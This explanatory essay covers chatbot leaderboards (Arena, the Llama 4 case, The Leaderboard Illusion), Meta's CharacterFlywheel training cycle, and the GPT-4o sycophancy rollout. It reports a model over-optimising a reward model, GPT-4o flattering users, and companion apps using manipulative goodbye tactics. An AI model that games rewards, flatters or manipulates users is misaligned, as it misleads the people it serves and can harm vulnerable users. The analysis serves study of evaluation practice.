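Developers can enter an unreleased model on Arena under a code name. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation* sets out the current policy. The site collects at least 1,000 votes, sends the results privately to the developer and takes the model down. The developer may test several variants and may withdraw one early. Every comparison includes at least one publicly available model, so the developer learns how its candidate does against rivals' products as well as its own. Arena also shares conversations from the test with the developer.

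The site began as a research project at UC Berkeley and became a company in April 2025. Preqin's *Arena*, a business profile, lists Anastasios Angelopoulos, Wei-Lin Chiang and Ion Stoica as the company's founders. Investors valued it at $600 million in May 2025, according to Wikiwand's *Arena (AI platform)*, and at $1.7 billion in January 2026. It raised another $200 million in October 2026 at a valuation of $3.1 billion, as *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026) reports.

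Constantin (2026), in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses*, reports that by June Arena was earning revenue at an annual rate of $100 million from evaluations it sells to AI developers and other businesses. Some of the companies Arena ranks are therefore its customers. Arena has published its ranking code but releases only a fraction of its data, so outsiders can check its method more easily than its results.

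### The Llama 4 case

In April 2025, Meta released Llama 4 Maverick, a model anyone could download. The launch announcement, which Willison reproduces, advertised a rating of 1417 on LMArena for "an experimental chat version", which was a different model from the one Meta had released. Meta's fine print described the experimental version as "optimized for conversationality", according to The Verge Today's *Meta llama 4 maverick benchmarks gaming*.

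In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised this version to suit human preferences. The site also released more than 2,000 of the model's comparisons, promised to add the public version and said it was updating its policies. Meta replied that it experiments with many variants. heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* notes that the rules did not specifically forbid customised models and that the entry's name included the word "Experimental". A Meta executive denied manipulating benchmark scores, according to Neowin's *Llama 4 maverick*.

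The released version ranked 35th later that month, when the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked Meta's chief executive about the result. In the interview transcript, *Mark Zuckerberg*, Zuckerberg says that it was "relatively easy" to tune a version of Maverick that could be "way at the top", and that the released version had no such tuning. He also says that optimising too much for benchmarks like this one had "led us astray", because it didn't produce the best product or the most use. Zuckerberg had a poor ranking to explain, which is a reason to discount his criticism of the site. But admitting that tuning for the site was easy didn't help Meta, and the two versions' results support the admission.

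In January 2026, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, told the Financial Times that the Llama 4 "results were fudged a little bit". According to Slashdot's *'Results Were Fudged'*, LeCun said the team had used different models for different benchmarks. That fits what happened on LMArena, although he was talking about the published results in general.

### Why style wins votes

The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) reports that the experimental Maverick consistently gave longer, more heavily formatted answers with frequent emoticons in the comparisons LMArena released. Nobody has published a test that changes one of these features at a time, so we can't tell from the gap between the two Mavericks which features won votes, though there are good reasons to suspect all of them. Annotators have favoured length since the early work on summarisation,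 and Chatbot Arena's voters tended to prefer answers that agreed with a user's invalid claim about morality or a relationship. Voters who can't check an answer may also take headings and bullet points as signs of care.

In 2024, LMSYS (2024), the research group then running the site, introduced a correction called style control. It adds terms to the Bradley-Terry formula for differences in answer length and in the number of headings, bold phrases and list items:

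log-odds that A wins = difference in strength + style effect × difference in style

The calculation estimates a strength for each model together with the effects of style, so the evidence for a style effect comes mainly from how results between the same models change when their answers differ more or less in style. If one model leads another by 70 points, a 60% win rate, and an estimated 50 of those points come from longer answers and more formatting, the corrected lead is 20 points, a 53% win rate.

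Like any correction for length, this one can discount useful detail as well as padding. The 2024 version also did not adjust for other features, such as praise, jokes, emoticons and a confident tone, so a developer could still benefit from flattery after losing the advantage from bold text. Adding a term for friendliness would create the same problem as correcting for length, since kindness is part of what makes an answer to a grieving person better.

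### *The Leaderboard Illusion*

Later in April 2025, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) published *The Leaderboard Illusion*, an audit of the site covering 2 million comparisons and 243 models. The team disclosed that several members worked at Cohere, a developer with models on the leaderboard. They had become suspicious when one of Cohere's models seemed to appear less often than its rivals.

The most serious finding in "The Leaderboard Illusion" (2025) was that a developer could privately test many variants of a model on Chatbot Arena and reveal only the best score, because the site published scores only for models that developers went on to release. Between January and March 2025, the researchers collected comparisons involving code-named models and asked the models who had made them. They attributed 27 to Meta, 10 to Google and none to a university. Counting the separate leaderboard for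 images brought Meta's total to 43. These figures are approximate because models can be wrong about who made them, and Meta's may be unusually high because the period covered the run-up to Llama 4.

Choosing the highest score exaggerates quality even when all the variants are equally good. Suppose a developer enters 27 such variants and each rating has a standard error of 10 points, which takes about 1,200 votes per variant. The highest rating will on average be about two standard errors, or 20 points, above the true value. The average excess is about 6 points with two variants and about 22 with 50.

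Singh and colleagues tried this on the live site by entering the same Cohere model twice. The two copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them. The team also ran simulations, but the paper reports the results inconsistently, giving a gain of about 100 points from 10 variants in one place and about 50 from 20 in another.

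They also found that some companies received far more of the site's data than others. OpenAI received an estimated 20.4% and Google 19.2%, while 41 fully open-source models together received 8.9%. To estimate how much training on such data helps, the team trained three versions of a 7-billion-parameter model, varying only the share of training examples that came from the site.

| Share of training data from the site | Win rate on ArenaHard | Score on MMLU |
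|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

ArenaHard consists of 500 difficult prompts that users had submitted to the site. An AI judge compares each answer to one from a small Llama model. The win rate on ArenaHard rose 112% in relative terms, while scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, did not improve.

205 of the 243 models had almost stopped appearing in comparisons, though the site's code listed only 47 as retired. Retirement can distort the ratings because visitors' questions change over time. In a simulation with four models, retiring one halfway through, just as the mix of tasks changed, produced a different ranking of all four. The retired model kept a rating based mainly on the old tasks, which affected the ratings of the models it had been compared with.

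### The reply and the new rules

LMArena's operators objected in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that Singh and colleagues had chosen the spread of scores in the simulation, so its results were unrelated to the real site. They estimated a boost of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking to zero as new votes arrive. If the variants are about equally good, this is much more plausible than 100 points, since the arithmetic above gives about 14 points for 50 variants with 3,000 votes each.

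LMArena also correctly called the 17-point gap between the identical copies statistical noise, since two copies measured with that precision would differ by about 12 points on average. But this doesn't answer the complaint that a developer who can hide the lower score can turn noise into a higher rank.

The dispute over data is partly about how models are classified. LMArena said that open models made up 40.9% of the total, not 8.8%. The published paper counts open-weight models, which anyone can download, separately from fully open-source ones, and its figures for the two add up to 38.6%. LMArena's operators acknowledged showing the best models more often to make the site more enjoyable. They said that every developer could test models privately, under a policy that had been public since March 2024, and that they had helped Cohere test nine unreleased models in 2025.

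They were right that the 112% gain came from a fixed test with an AI judge and no human votes. Singh and colleagues chose that test because its rankings correlate very closely with the site's. But a correlation across existing models doesn't guarantee that a model trained specifically on such prompts would gain as much with real voters, so the size of the advantage is still unknown.

The site has since adopted some of the paper's recommendations. In September 2025 it introduced a "preliminary" label, which now marks the score of any model tested anonymously before release until enough new votes arrive. It keeps a public list of retired models, and its policy now describes each public model's chance of being shown as "typically uniform", with adjustments. Two other rules address what went wrong with Llama 4. A developer that wants a score listed shortly before a public release must confirm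 in writing that the tested and released versions are identical, and Arena removes the model if they differ.

Singh and colleagues' most urgent requests were that Arena publish every score, including those of abandoned variants, and limit private tests to perhaps three at a time. The current policy does neither. New votes can correct a lucky score fully if Arena discards the old votes, but only partly if it keeps them. Combining the winner's first 1,200 votes with 2,000 new ones would reduce the 20-point excess to about 7.5 points.

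New votes don't remove an advantage that comes from matching voters' tastes. Suppose the true ratings of the 27 variants have a standard deviation of 10 points. The top variant will then score about 28 points above the average, and about half of that lead will remain after any number of new votes. LMArena sees this as a benefit, since a good benchmark helps developers find their best model. It is a benefit only if the remaining 14 points come from better answers rather than more charming ones, and one can't tell which from the votes alone.

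### How much are the votes worth?

Visitors bring their own questions, which makes the test hard to memorise. Singh and colleagues found that only 7.3% of the prompts from December 2024 appeared again word for word in January. Blinding stops a famous name from winning votes. The site had also collected more than 10 million votes by June 2026, far more than a developer could afford to pay for. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) found in *Chatbot Arena* that votes from the site's early days agreed well with the judgements of expert raters. This is evidence that visitors notice quality, but it comes from weaker models, whose mistakes were probably easier to spot.

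The site's visitors choose to take part and lean towards software developers. Singh and colleagues cite a sample of 33,000 conversations that included dozens of questions about Star Trek and none that mentioned Chaucer. A large number of votes reduces random error but does not remove the effect of tastes the voters share. Blinding fails if a voter asks a model who made it, as the auditors did, and other researchers have shown that organised voters could use such tricks to move a model up the rankings. The site makes this harder with bot detection and limits on votes per address.

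Arena keeps finding new biases to correct. In May 2026 it began counting votes from ordinary chats that it had turned into comparisons partway through. These voters favoured the answer on the left, and they also favoured models from the company whose model they had just been talking to. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* describes adding a term to the formula for each bias, as style control does for length. This works well for biases that someone has noticed and can measure.

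Specialised sites give voters more to judge than a chat reply. *DSArena* (2026) has people compare complete data analyses and record their reasons, and describes similar sites for code completion and scientific questions. In June 2026, Arena launched a leaderboard that ranks AI agents partly by what happens during real tasks, such as whether users download the files or have to correct the agent. In October it added an index of unauthorised actions, false attribution and deceptive claims to have finished a task. A visitor comparing two polished answers could easily miss these behaviours.

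Arena has also begun to use automated rankings in place of some human votes. Its AutoEvals, launched in July, rank models using reward models built from millions of past votes, according to its *Product Changelog*. Developers can get a score from AutoEvals without waiting for visitors to vote, but the reward models will reflect voters' tastes as well as their judgement, and tuning candidate models against them risks over-optimisation.

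## What does one full cycle of feedback, training and testing look like?

Few developers have published a complete account of how they turn feedback into a released model. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes every stage for the model behind AI Studio, where people create AI characters and chat with them on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The team built 15 versions between March 2024 and March 2025, seven of them before the public launch in July 2024.

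The goal was engagement, meaning how often and how much people chatted, so a successful version wasn't necessarily more truthful or better for its users. The models are also old now, and the team is reporting on Meta's own product with data that only Meta holds.

When Meta (2024) launched AI Studio, it suggested characters that could teach people to cook, write Instagram captions or make memes. In August 2026, Meta stopped letting people create or edit characters, but it is keeping existing ones and moving them to newer systems.

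### Choosing and labelling conversations

Each cycle begins with the conversations people have had with the current version. There are millions, too many to label, so the team selects a sample. Filters first remove private and unsafe material, then a program groups similar prompts and drops near-duplicates. Finally, the team adjusts the mix so that at least 10% of the sample is opening exchanges, because first impressions matter, and no character supplies more than 3%. Without that limit, a few popular characters could shape how all the others talk.

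The team also collects conversations from inside the company, where data vendors, user researchers and content specialists chat with each finished version and give feedback on particular faults. Besides seeing what users do in public traffic, the team can use these internal conversations to look for problems it already suspects.

In static annotation, annotators read a past conversation and judge the last reply. In live annotation, they chat with a character and judge its replies after every turn. They may answer set questions, choose the more engaging of two replies or rewrite a poor one. The questions changed as new faults appeared, but annotators were always asked whether the character had refused a harmless request and whether its reply followed a stock pattern.

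In separate live sessions, annotators mildly provoke a character to see whether it stays in role. For example, if someone created a gruff lighthouse keeper who never uses slang, an annotator might try to get him to write "lol". When both replies offered break character, the annotator writes a better one.

Before training on the resulting preference pairs, the team filters them by how much the two replies differ in features such as length and number of emojis. This makes the reward model less likely to learn that longer replies, or replies with more emojis, are better.

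### From labels to a new version

The team trains two reward models on the pairs. One scores a single reply, and the other compares two replies and picks the better one. Only the first guides reinforcement learning, but both help to evaluate the result, since a chatbot that has learned to exploit one may not be able to exploit the other. Both models still learn any mistakes their annotators share.

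Supervised fine-tuning starts from Llama 3.1 70B. For each recent prompt, a model writes several replies, and the team keeps the one with the highest reward if it passes a set threshold. Some of these replies come from a 405-billion-parameter model that is too expensive to offer to the public. The team mixes in safety examples and some of Llama's original training data to preserve general abilities. It then uses a small round of DPO to patch urgent safety and style problems.

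Reinforcement learning produces most of the gains in engagement. The team began with online DPO and switched to GRPO after an A/B test in which GRPO increased the share of days on which people chatted by 1.5%. Each training example is a fixed conversation history, and the model writes only the next reply, so training can't reward a reply for improving the conversation five turns later.

The team first chose those histories by looking for prompts where the model's replies got low scores. This selected four times too many role-play and romantic prompts, because the reward model gave lower scores to long conversations in general. The team now also looks for prompts where scores vary widely between replies. This suits GRPO, which gets no training signal from a group of replies that all score the same.

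### Offline checks and the live test

Before launch, annotators chatted with two models at once and chose the better reply at each turn. The software then continued from one of the two replies at random, regardless of the annotator's choice, so that the direction of the conversation wouldn't favor either model. For later versions, the team relied on win rates calculated by the reward models on conversations kept out of training. It also ran standard benchmarks and counted faults such as preaching and long blocks of text without breaks. A version had to pass automated safety checks and adversarial testing before deployment.

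The final test was live. The team randomly assigned about 10% of traffic to the new version and 10% to the current one, and compared them after seven days on two measures:

breadth = average share of days on which a user was active

depth = total activity / number of users who were active at all

Nie and colleagues give messages sent as an example of activity but don't define the term exactly. They calculate uncertainty from each user's total, whereas Meta's heart-reaction study treated every prompt as independent.

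Depth is easy to misread because it leaves out people who never chat. Suppose 100 people send 20 messages each, and a new version attracts another 10 who send 5 each. Depth falls from 20 to 18.6 messages per person, even though nobody is chatting less. Depth would rise if a new version drove away casual users.

### What did fifteen versions achieve?

Annotators preferred the third version's replies to GPT-4o's in 37.4% of comparisons, and the seventh version's in 46.2%. The second version had scored 38.5%, so measuring from the third slightly overstates the improvement. GPT-4o was still ahead at launch.

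Each version won only 50.2% to 52.5% of comparisons with the one before, and it would take about 250,000 comparisons to distinguish 50.2% from a tie. But these small gains are consistent with the total improvement. If we combine them using the Bradley-Terry formula, a model that started at 38.5% against GPT-4o should have reached about 45% by version 7.

After launch, a new version followed every three to six weeks. The table shows the change in engagement in each A/B test and how often the reward model scored the new version's replies higher than the old one's.

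| Version | Breadth | Depth | Reward model win rate, user traffic | Reward model win rate, internal traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | −0.4% | +3.5% | 52.2% | 49.7% |
| 9 | +1.7% | +1.4% | 53.6% | 59.4% |
| 10 | +2.1% | +3.8% | 63.7% | 65.8% |
| 11 | +4.5% | +18.2% | 66.5% | 63.7% |
| 12 | +0.05% | −2.9% | 70.7% | 43.7% |
| 13 | +2.1% | +19.4% | 58.8% | 57.3% |
| 14 | +8.8% | +11.2% | 68.1% | 57.3% |
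| 15 | +0.4% | +5.0% | 55.7% | 50.3% |

Six of these eight versions improved on both measures, according to Nie and colleagues' own figures. They count seven, but version 8 lost a little breadth. Both gains were statistically significant for versions 10, 11, 13 and 14.

If every gain had lasted and compounded, breadth would have risen by about 21% in total and depth by about 74%, but a series of one-week tests can't show whether that happened. Not all of the gain came from better conversation. Version 9 introduced pictures on request, and version 10 let characters send them unprompted, which the team calls the main reason for version 10's gain.

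Characters also became much better at staying in role. An AI judge found that they broke their instructions in 26.6% of version 2's replies and 5.8% of version 8's. On a broader set of prompts, the rate fell less, from about 27% for the first version to 16% for the last.

The cycle worked well on specific faults that people could identify. When users wrote in Hindi, the chatbot often answered in English, and the reward model also gave higher scores to English replies. The team collected extra preference pairs to correct the reward model and built new training examples from the failures. On a deliberately hard test, wrong-language replies fell from 75% to 1.5%. In the wider results, though, version 15 still replied in Hindi to users who wrote in Hindi only 86% of the time.

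Other abilities got worse. Version 7 scored 50.5% on MATH, a set of competition problems, compared with 68.0% for the Llama model it came from. On MBPP, a set of short programming tasks, it scored 66.6%, compared with 86.0%. By version 14, the MATH score had recovered to 58.7%, but the MBPP score had dropped further, to 55.8%. This may have been a reasonable trade for AI Studio, since few people ask its characters to write code, but it would be a bad one for a general assistant.

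### Why did version 12 fail?

The reward model rated version 12 higher than any other version. On conversations from user traffic, it scored the new replies higher 70.7% of the time. But on internal traffic the figure was only 43.7%, and in the live test depth fell by 2.9% while breadth hardly changed.

Nie and colleagues diagnose over-optimisation. The model had learned to score well with the reward model on the kind of conversation that dominated its training data, but the improvement didn't carry over to other conversations or to users. They also describe a surge in emojis around this version, but their full results show emojis in 16.7% of its replies, a smaller share than in version 10's.

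Depth fell only slightly in live use (95% interval 0.2% to 5.6%), so the more striking failure is that such a large predicted improvement produced no gain.

The team responded with a rule that the reward model's win rate should stay below 65%, and ideally around 60%. The team says the next three versions kept to this rule. However, version 14's win rate on user traffic was 68.1%, and it had the largest gain in breadth of any version. Version 11 had also done very well, with a win rate of 66.5%. The rule would have blocked both of these versions, two of the best, if applied strictly to win rates on user traffic. It fits better with win rates from the reward model that reads both replies together, which were 64.0% for version 14 and 66.8% for version 12.

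A large gap between the win rates on the two kinds of traffic looks like a more useful warning. Version 12's win rates were 27 points apart, and the next largest gap was 11 points. It was also the only version to score far below 50% on internal traffic. But many rules would fit a single failure equally well, and the next failure may look different.

### Why thumbs didn't steer the training

The AI Studio team used annotators' preferences as its main reward in reinforcement learning and left out user signals, which Meta's heart-reaction study included. User signals stayed noisy even after heavy filtering, whereas the team could control which pairs its annotators judged and how they judged them.

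The team tested five signals: hearts, thumbs-up, thumbs-down, written feedback, and whether the user sent another message within ten minutes. It used only thumbs-up and continued conversation, and only to help choose replies for supervised fine-tuning. In a small study, predictions of these two signals mostly agreed with the preference model about which versions were better, but the team found four biases that made them dangerous to optimise directly.

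Users tend to give a thumbs-up late in a conversation. Someone planning a party may ignore a useful question about the number of guests, then give a thumbs-up to the finished plan. A model trained on that feedback learns to skip the question and write a long plan immediately. Users also give a thumbs-up when saying goodbye, as they do with hearts, so training can reward flattery.

The ratio of positive to negative ratings also differs between tasks such as romantic role-play and image generation. A model that predicts thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings can therefore do well by recognising the task and ignoring the quality of the reply. The score advantage this gives to some tasks cancels out when training compares several replies to the same prompt, unless a reply can gain that advantage by changing the subject, for instance by turning a chat about homework romantic.

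The fourth bias comes from earlier turns. If a user is already delighted with the conversation, the model predicts a thumbs-up for the next reply even when that reply is dull.

Earlier turns can also affect the chatbot independently of the reward. The team removed every emoji from the text before the reward model scored it, so that emojis could not directly raise the score. The average number of emojis per reply still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps. Nie and colleagues conclude that the chatbot was copying the style of earlier turns, and they now clean up the conversation histories as well. Alternatively, the reward model may have given higher scores to a bubbly tone, and emoji use rose with it.

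### Are three opinions better than one?

To find out whether triple review was worth the cost, the team had three people label each pair in a set of user conversations and trained reward models on different selections of the labels. It then tested each reward model against one randomly chosen label per pair, and separately on only the pairs where all three annotators agreed. These are the results for the model that scores one reply at a time.

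| Labels used in training | Accuracy against one random label | Accuracy on unanimous pairs |
|---|---|---|
| None of the new ones | 59.0% | 66.8% |
| Unanimous pairs only | 59.0% | 70.9% |
| All three labels, including conflicts | 58.9% | 70.6% |
| One random label per pair | 60.2% | 71.0% |

Training on one annotator's label per pair worked as well as training on three, but testing required the extra labels because the improvement barely showed when measured against single labels. When annotators split two to one, even a model that always picks the majority answer will match a randomly chosen label only two times in three.

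So a team with a limited budget can buy one label per pair for training and three per pair for a smaller test set. Unanimous labels aren't proof of quality, because three people choosing at random between two responses would all agree a quarter of the time. A test made up only of unanimous pairs also doesn't measure how the model handles questions that divide people. Nie and colleagues warn that the result may not extend to factual work, where a wrong label is more than a difference of taste.

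### How quickly does feedback go stale?

Labels from one month did not predict the next month's labels well. The team trained four reward models, each on all the data available by a given date, and tested them on every batch of labels. The table shows their accuracy on live chats, where random guessing would score 50%.

| Data up to | September batch | October batch | November batch | December batch |
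|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23 September 2024 | 60.8% | 50.3% | 50.0% | 51.3% |
| 18 October | 63.4% | 64.4% | 51.0% | 52.1% |
| 18 November | 64.5% | 62.4% | 62.8% | 54.6% |
| 29 December | 64.4% | 63.1% | 64.8% | 66.9% |

The September model had become useless on live chats within a month. Its accuracy dropped less on static conversations, from 72.5% on its own batch to between 56% and 58% on later ones. Adding new data fixed the problem each time without reducing accuracy on older batches. The team credits this to keeping its annotation guidelines consistent, since labels collected under conflicting rules would have given the reward model conflicting training signals.

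Prompts also become outdated. The team continued reinforcement learning from the same partly trained model, using prompts from conversations with either the latest version or earlier ones. In an A/B test, the newer prompts led to 10.6% more depth and 1.6% more breadth. The gain in breadth is about as large as the one from switching to GRPO, so recent data may matter as much as a better algorithm.

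### What does engagement leave out?

Someone who tells a chatbot about a quarrel with her sister might get such good advice that she closes the app and calls her sister. That conversation would score lower on both of Meta's measures than an evening of sympathetic chat. The results table for all 15 versions includes false refusals, response length and programming scores, but no measure of whether people were better off.

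Some ways of increasing engagement are bad for users. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025) collected 1,200 replies from six companion apps to users' goodbyes and identified six manipulative tactics, such as ignoring the goodbye or implying that leaving would hurt the chatbot. Such a reply may well prompt the user to send another message within ten minutes, one of the signals the AI Studio team used to select training examples.

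A one-week test can also make early appeal look like lasting value. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) took Llama 3.1 70B, the model AI Studio also started from, and adjusted its internal activity to make it warmer or colder. They randomly assigned 2,028 UK adults to talk to one of five versions every weekday for four weeks.

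At the first session, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the lead had shrunk to 4 points. If it shrank steadily, it averaged about 10 points in the first week and 7 over the whole month. People also grew more attached to the warm versions. They felt sadder when conversations ended and were more inclined to seek AI companionship in future. For every 23 people given a warm version instead of a cold one, about one additional person came to want the chatbot more while liking it less.

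After the month, warmth had made no measurable difference to people's emotional or social health. Kirk and colleagues conclude that the short-term preferences developers usually train on overstate how much people will approve of such behaviour in the long run.

Other trials don't find that companion chatbots harm the average user. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) assigned people to use a companion chatbot or play word games for at least ten minutes a day, and found no significant difference in loneliness or social health. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) reports that the trial included 183 people and lasted 21 days, and that four weeks later the word games were more habit-forming than the chatbot. A trial that small could easily miss a modest effect, or a serious one in a few people.

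In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, a joint study by MIT and OpenAI, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. Those who used it longer ended up lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable, even after the researchers adjusted for their starting levels. But participants chose how long to spend, so loneliness may have led them to use ChatGPT more.

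The longest study, *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), has the same problem. It surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a popular site for chatting with AI characters, and reached 439 of them again about a year later. People who stayed heavily engaged had slightly lower well-being, mostly because they spent less time with other people in person, according to the study's analysis. But the researchers measured that time only in the second survey, so they can't tell whether chatting replaced time with friends or filled time that people already spent alone. They nevertheless argue that time spent and frequency of use are poor main goals for a companion, because neither measures what the user has given up.

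None of these studies tested AI Studio or showed that its gains in engagement hurt anyone, but they do give good reason not to assume that benefit rose by 19% because chatting did. Meta has since restricted the product for teenagers. In a January 2026 update to *Empowering Parents, Protecting Teens*, Mosseri and Wang (2025) announced that teenagers would lose access to AI characters until a new version with parental controls was ready.

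Developers could add a check for dependence to their offline tests. *CoMPASS* (2026) measures whether a model encourages a user who has withdrawn from other people and treats the chatbot as one of the most important relationships in their life. The test cases are deliberately extreme. A model could handle all of them well and still keep an ordinary user chatting for an extra hour every night. The developer would have to ask the user some months later whether that time had done any good.

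## Who decides on release when the evidence conflicts?

Version 12 of Meta's characters had the best reward model score of any version, but its live test was disappointing. Developers often face conflicts like this before a launch, when they can still hold a model back, and someone has to decide which evidence to believe.

### How results reach the decision

OpenAI's update to GPT-4o in April 2025 is the best-documented case. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) traced its development in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. Engineers made many versions with slightly different training recipes and kept the handful that scored highest on intelligence and safety. OpenAI tested these on live users. The Model Behavior team, which is responsible for ChatGPT's tone, then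 tested the favourite by hand. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, oversaw the update.

Several groups contribute to a decision like this, and each has a different view of the model.

| Group | What it contributes | What it can easily miss |
|---|---|---|
| Data suppliers | Preference labels, reports of specific faults | How the developer weighs their labels against other rewards |
| Post-training | Candidate models and their offline scores | Faults that no test measures |
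| Model behaviour | Impressions and examples from hands-on use | How common a fault is |
| Safety | Results of tests for serious harm | Everyday habits that do harm slowly |
| Product | Ratings, complaints, return visits | Harm that users enjoy or don't notice |
| Leadership | The launch date and the final decision | Whatever the other groups' summaries leave out |

Evidence gets shorter as it passes from testers to the people deciding on release. A tester may have thirty conversations that illustrate a worry, but the people in the final meeting may see one line about tone beside a table of win rates.

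The groups also have different goals. Turley told the Times that OpenAI began tracking how often people used ChatGPT in early 2023, and that some colleagues asked why it mattered. By April 2025, the share of users who returned daily or weekly had become an important measure. But in *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, Lambert (2025) reports that leading people who train model behaviour at several companies told him they weren't considering retention at all. Both accounts can be true, since the people who train a model may have different goals from the people who choose which version to ship.

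### Which results can stop a launch?

Developers have written their firmest rules for catastrophic risks. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a group of senior staff called the Safety Advisory Group recommends the safeguards a powerful model needs. OpenAI's leadership can approve or reject the recommendation, and a board committee oversees these decisions. If a model reaches the "High" threshold for a dangerous capability, OpenAI may not deploy it until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. At the "Critical" threshold, OpenAI also needs safeguards during development.

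OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written in 2026 to meet Californian and European rules, covers four risks: hacking, weapons such as biological agents, harmful manipulation and loss of control over the model. Its definition of severe harm includes contributing materially to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage in a single incident. If the risk remaining after safeguards is too high, OpenAI does not deploy the model. If the risk is acceptable, the company must record its reasoning and any foreseeable conditions that could undermine it. OpenAI has sometimes treated a model as having crossed a danger threshold only because tests couldn't rule that out.

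That practice puts the burden of proof on the people who want to launch. But the four categories don't obviously cover a chatbot that lavishly praises people's bad ideas. The framework's examples of harmful manipulation are mostly influence operations and election interference. OpenAI calls its approach to that risk exploratory and relies mainly on monitoring after release. The framework also requires a written case for going ahead, but not a record of who disagreed.

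These rules are still changing. OpenAI now considers its original Preparedness Framework, written largely in December 2023, obsolete for models that can hack autonomously, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*.

Other leading developers, including Anthropic and Google DeepMind, have also published safety policies. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* finds that such policies share conditions for halting development and plans for internal and external oversight, but it stresses that each takes a distinct approach. OpenAI's chain of approval is therefore a poor guide to who signs off elsewhere. At Anthropic, research leaders made the final decision after the 24-hour check on Mythos Preview, but that check governed internal use, a separate decision from public release.

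### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in the year after the model launched in May 2024. For each update, engineers tested many small changes separately, then combined them into one model and evaluated the result. The April 2025 update included changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and recent data. Each had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they may have made the model sycophantic.

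The business-plan example from earlier shows how this can happen. The frank answer starts with a reward 0.20 higher than the flattering one, and after training with β at 0.05, the model gives the frank answer 98% of the time. If each of three changes reduces that lead by 0.08, any one alone lowers the share of frank answers to 92%, a drop that a team might overlook or accept in return for another benefit. Two changes lower it to 69%, and all three lower it to 31%. A team testing the changes one at a time would predict a total loss of about 20 percentage points, but the actual loss would be 67.

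One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI had reason to think it would help, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But the company came to believe that the combined changes had weakened its primary reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. The Times reports that staff found they had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked. Lambert, judging from outside the company, suspects that the new reward was too easy for the model to exploit.

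The usual tests didn't reveal the model's sycophancy. Offline evaluations, including those of behaviour, generally looked good. In the A/B test, users preferred the answers of a version known internally as HH and were more likely to come back daily, according to four employees. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its launch process, although its Model Spec explicitly discouraged the behaviour. Anthropic had developed such a test in 2022.

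Some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but its test results were good. OpenAI had to decide which to trust, and it launched the model because the users who had tried it seemed to like it. The company later called this decision "the wrong call".

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Sam Altman announced that the update had improved both intelligence and personality. Complaints began almost at once. When one user jokingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. Late on Sunday night, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery. On Monday 28 April, it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

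The rollback removed HH but did not fully fix the sycophancy. The restored version, known as GG, dated from late March, and Altman had said that "the last couple of" updates were too sycophantic. According to the Times, OpenAI kept GG because going back further would have lost improvements in mathematics, science and coding.

The Times found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine were hospitalized and three died. HH was live for only a few days, so it can't be blamed for most of these cases, and we can't tell from them how many of the crises would have happened anyway. But the cases were serious enough that OpenAI could not treat flattery as only a matter of taste.

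### Did the testers name the problem?

OpenAI's account and the Times's differ on how clear the warning was. OpenAI wrote that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during internal hands-on testing, and that some testers were more concerned about the change in tone and style. The Times reports that the Model Behavior team found HH too eager to keep the conversation going and to validate users with over-the-top language. Three employees said the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy.

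The accounts can be partly reconciled. OpenAI acknowledges that staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, but a discussion on Slack differs from a formal finding in a test report. "Too eager to validate" also describes tone, so a tester could have written it without using the word "sycophancy", and a manager could have read it as a complaint about style.

Neither source is neutral. OpenAI had access to its own records when it published its explanation a week after the launch, but it also had a reputation to protect. The employees spoke to the Times months later, knowing how things had turned out, and people often remember their doubts as clearer than they were. The Times cites three sources for the Slack channel but only one member of Model Behavior for the team's verdict that HH felt off.

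The disagreement affects what needs fixing. If the testers had only a vague unease, OpenAI needed to help them turn it into something testable. If they had named the fault and leaders launched anyway, better testing would not have been enough, because the testers had no power to stop or even delay the launch. On both accounts, the people who decided knew that some experts had doubts.

Some well-respected people in AI told Lambert they thought OpenAI had made the model flattering on purpose and withdrawn it only because of the reaction. He disagrees and blames errors in training and evaluation. He estimates that OpenAI checks hundreds of signals before a release, and argues that researchers who have spent their careers improving measurable scores find it hard to let a gut feeling outweigh those scores. The Times's reporting suggests a third possibility, that a team that valued return visits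 chose a flattering model from a shortlist, though nobody had set out to build one.

### What has OpenAI changed since?

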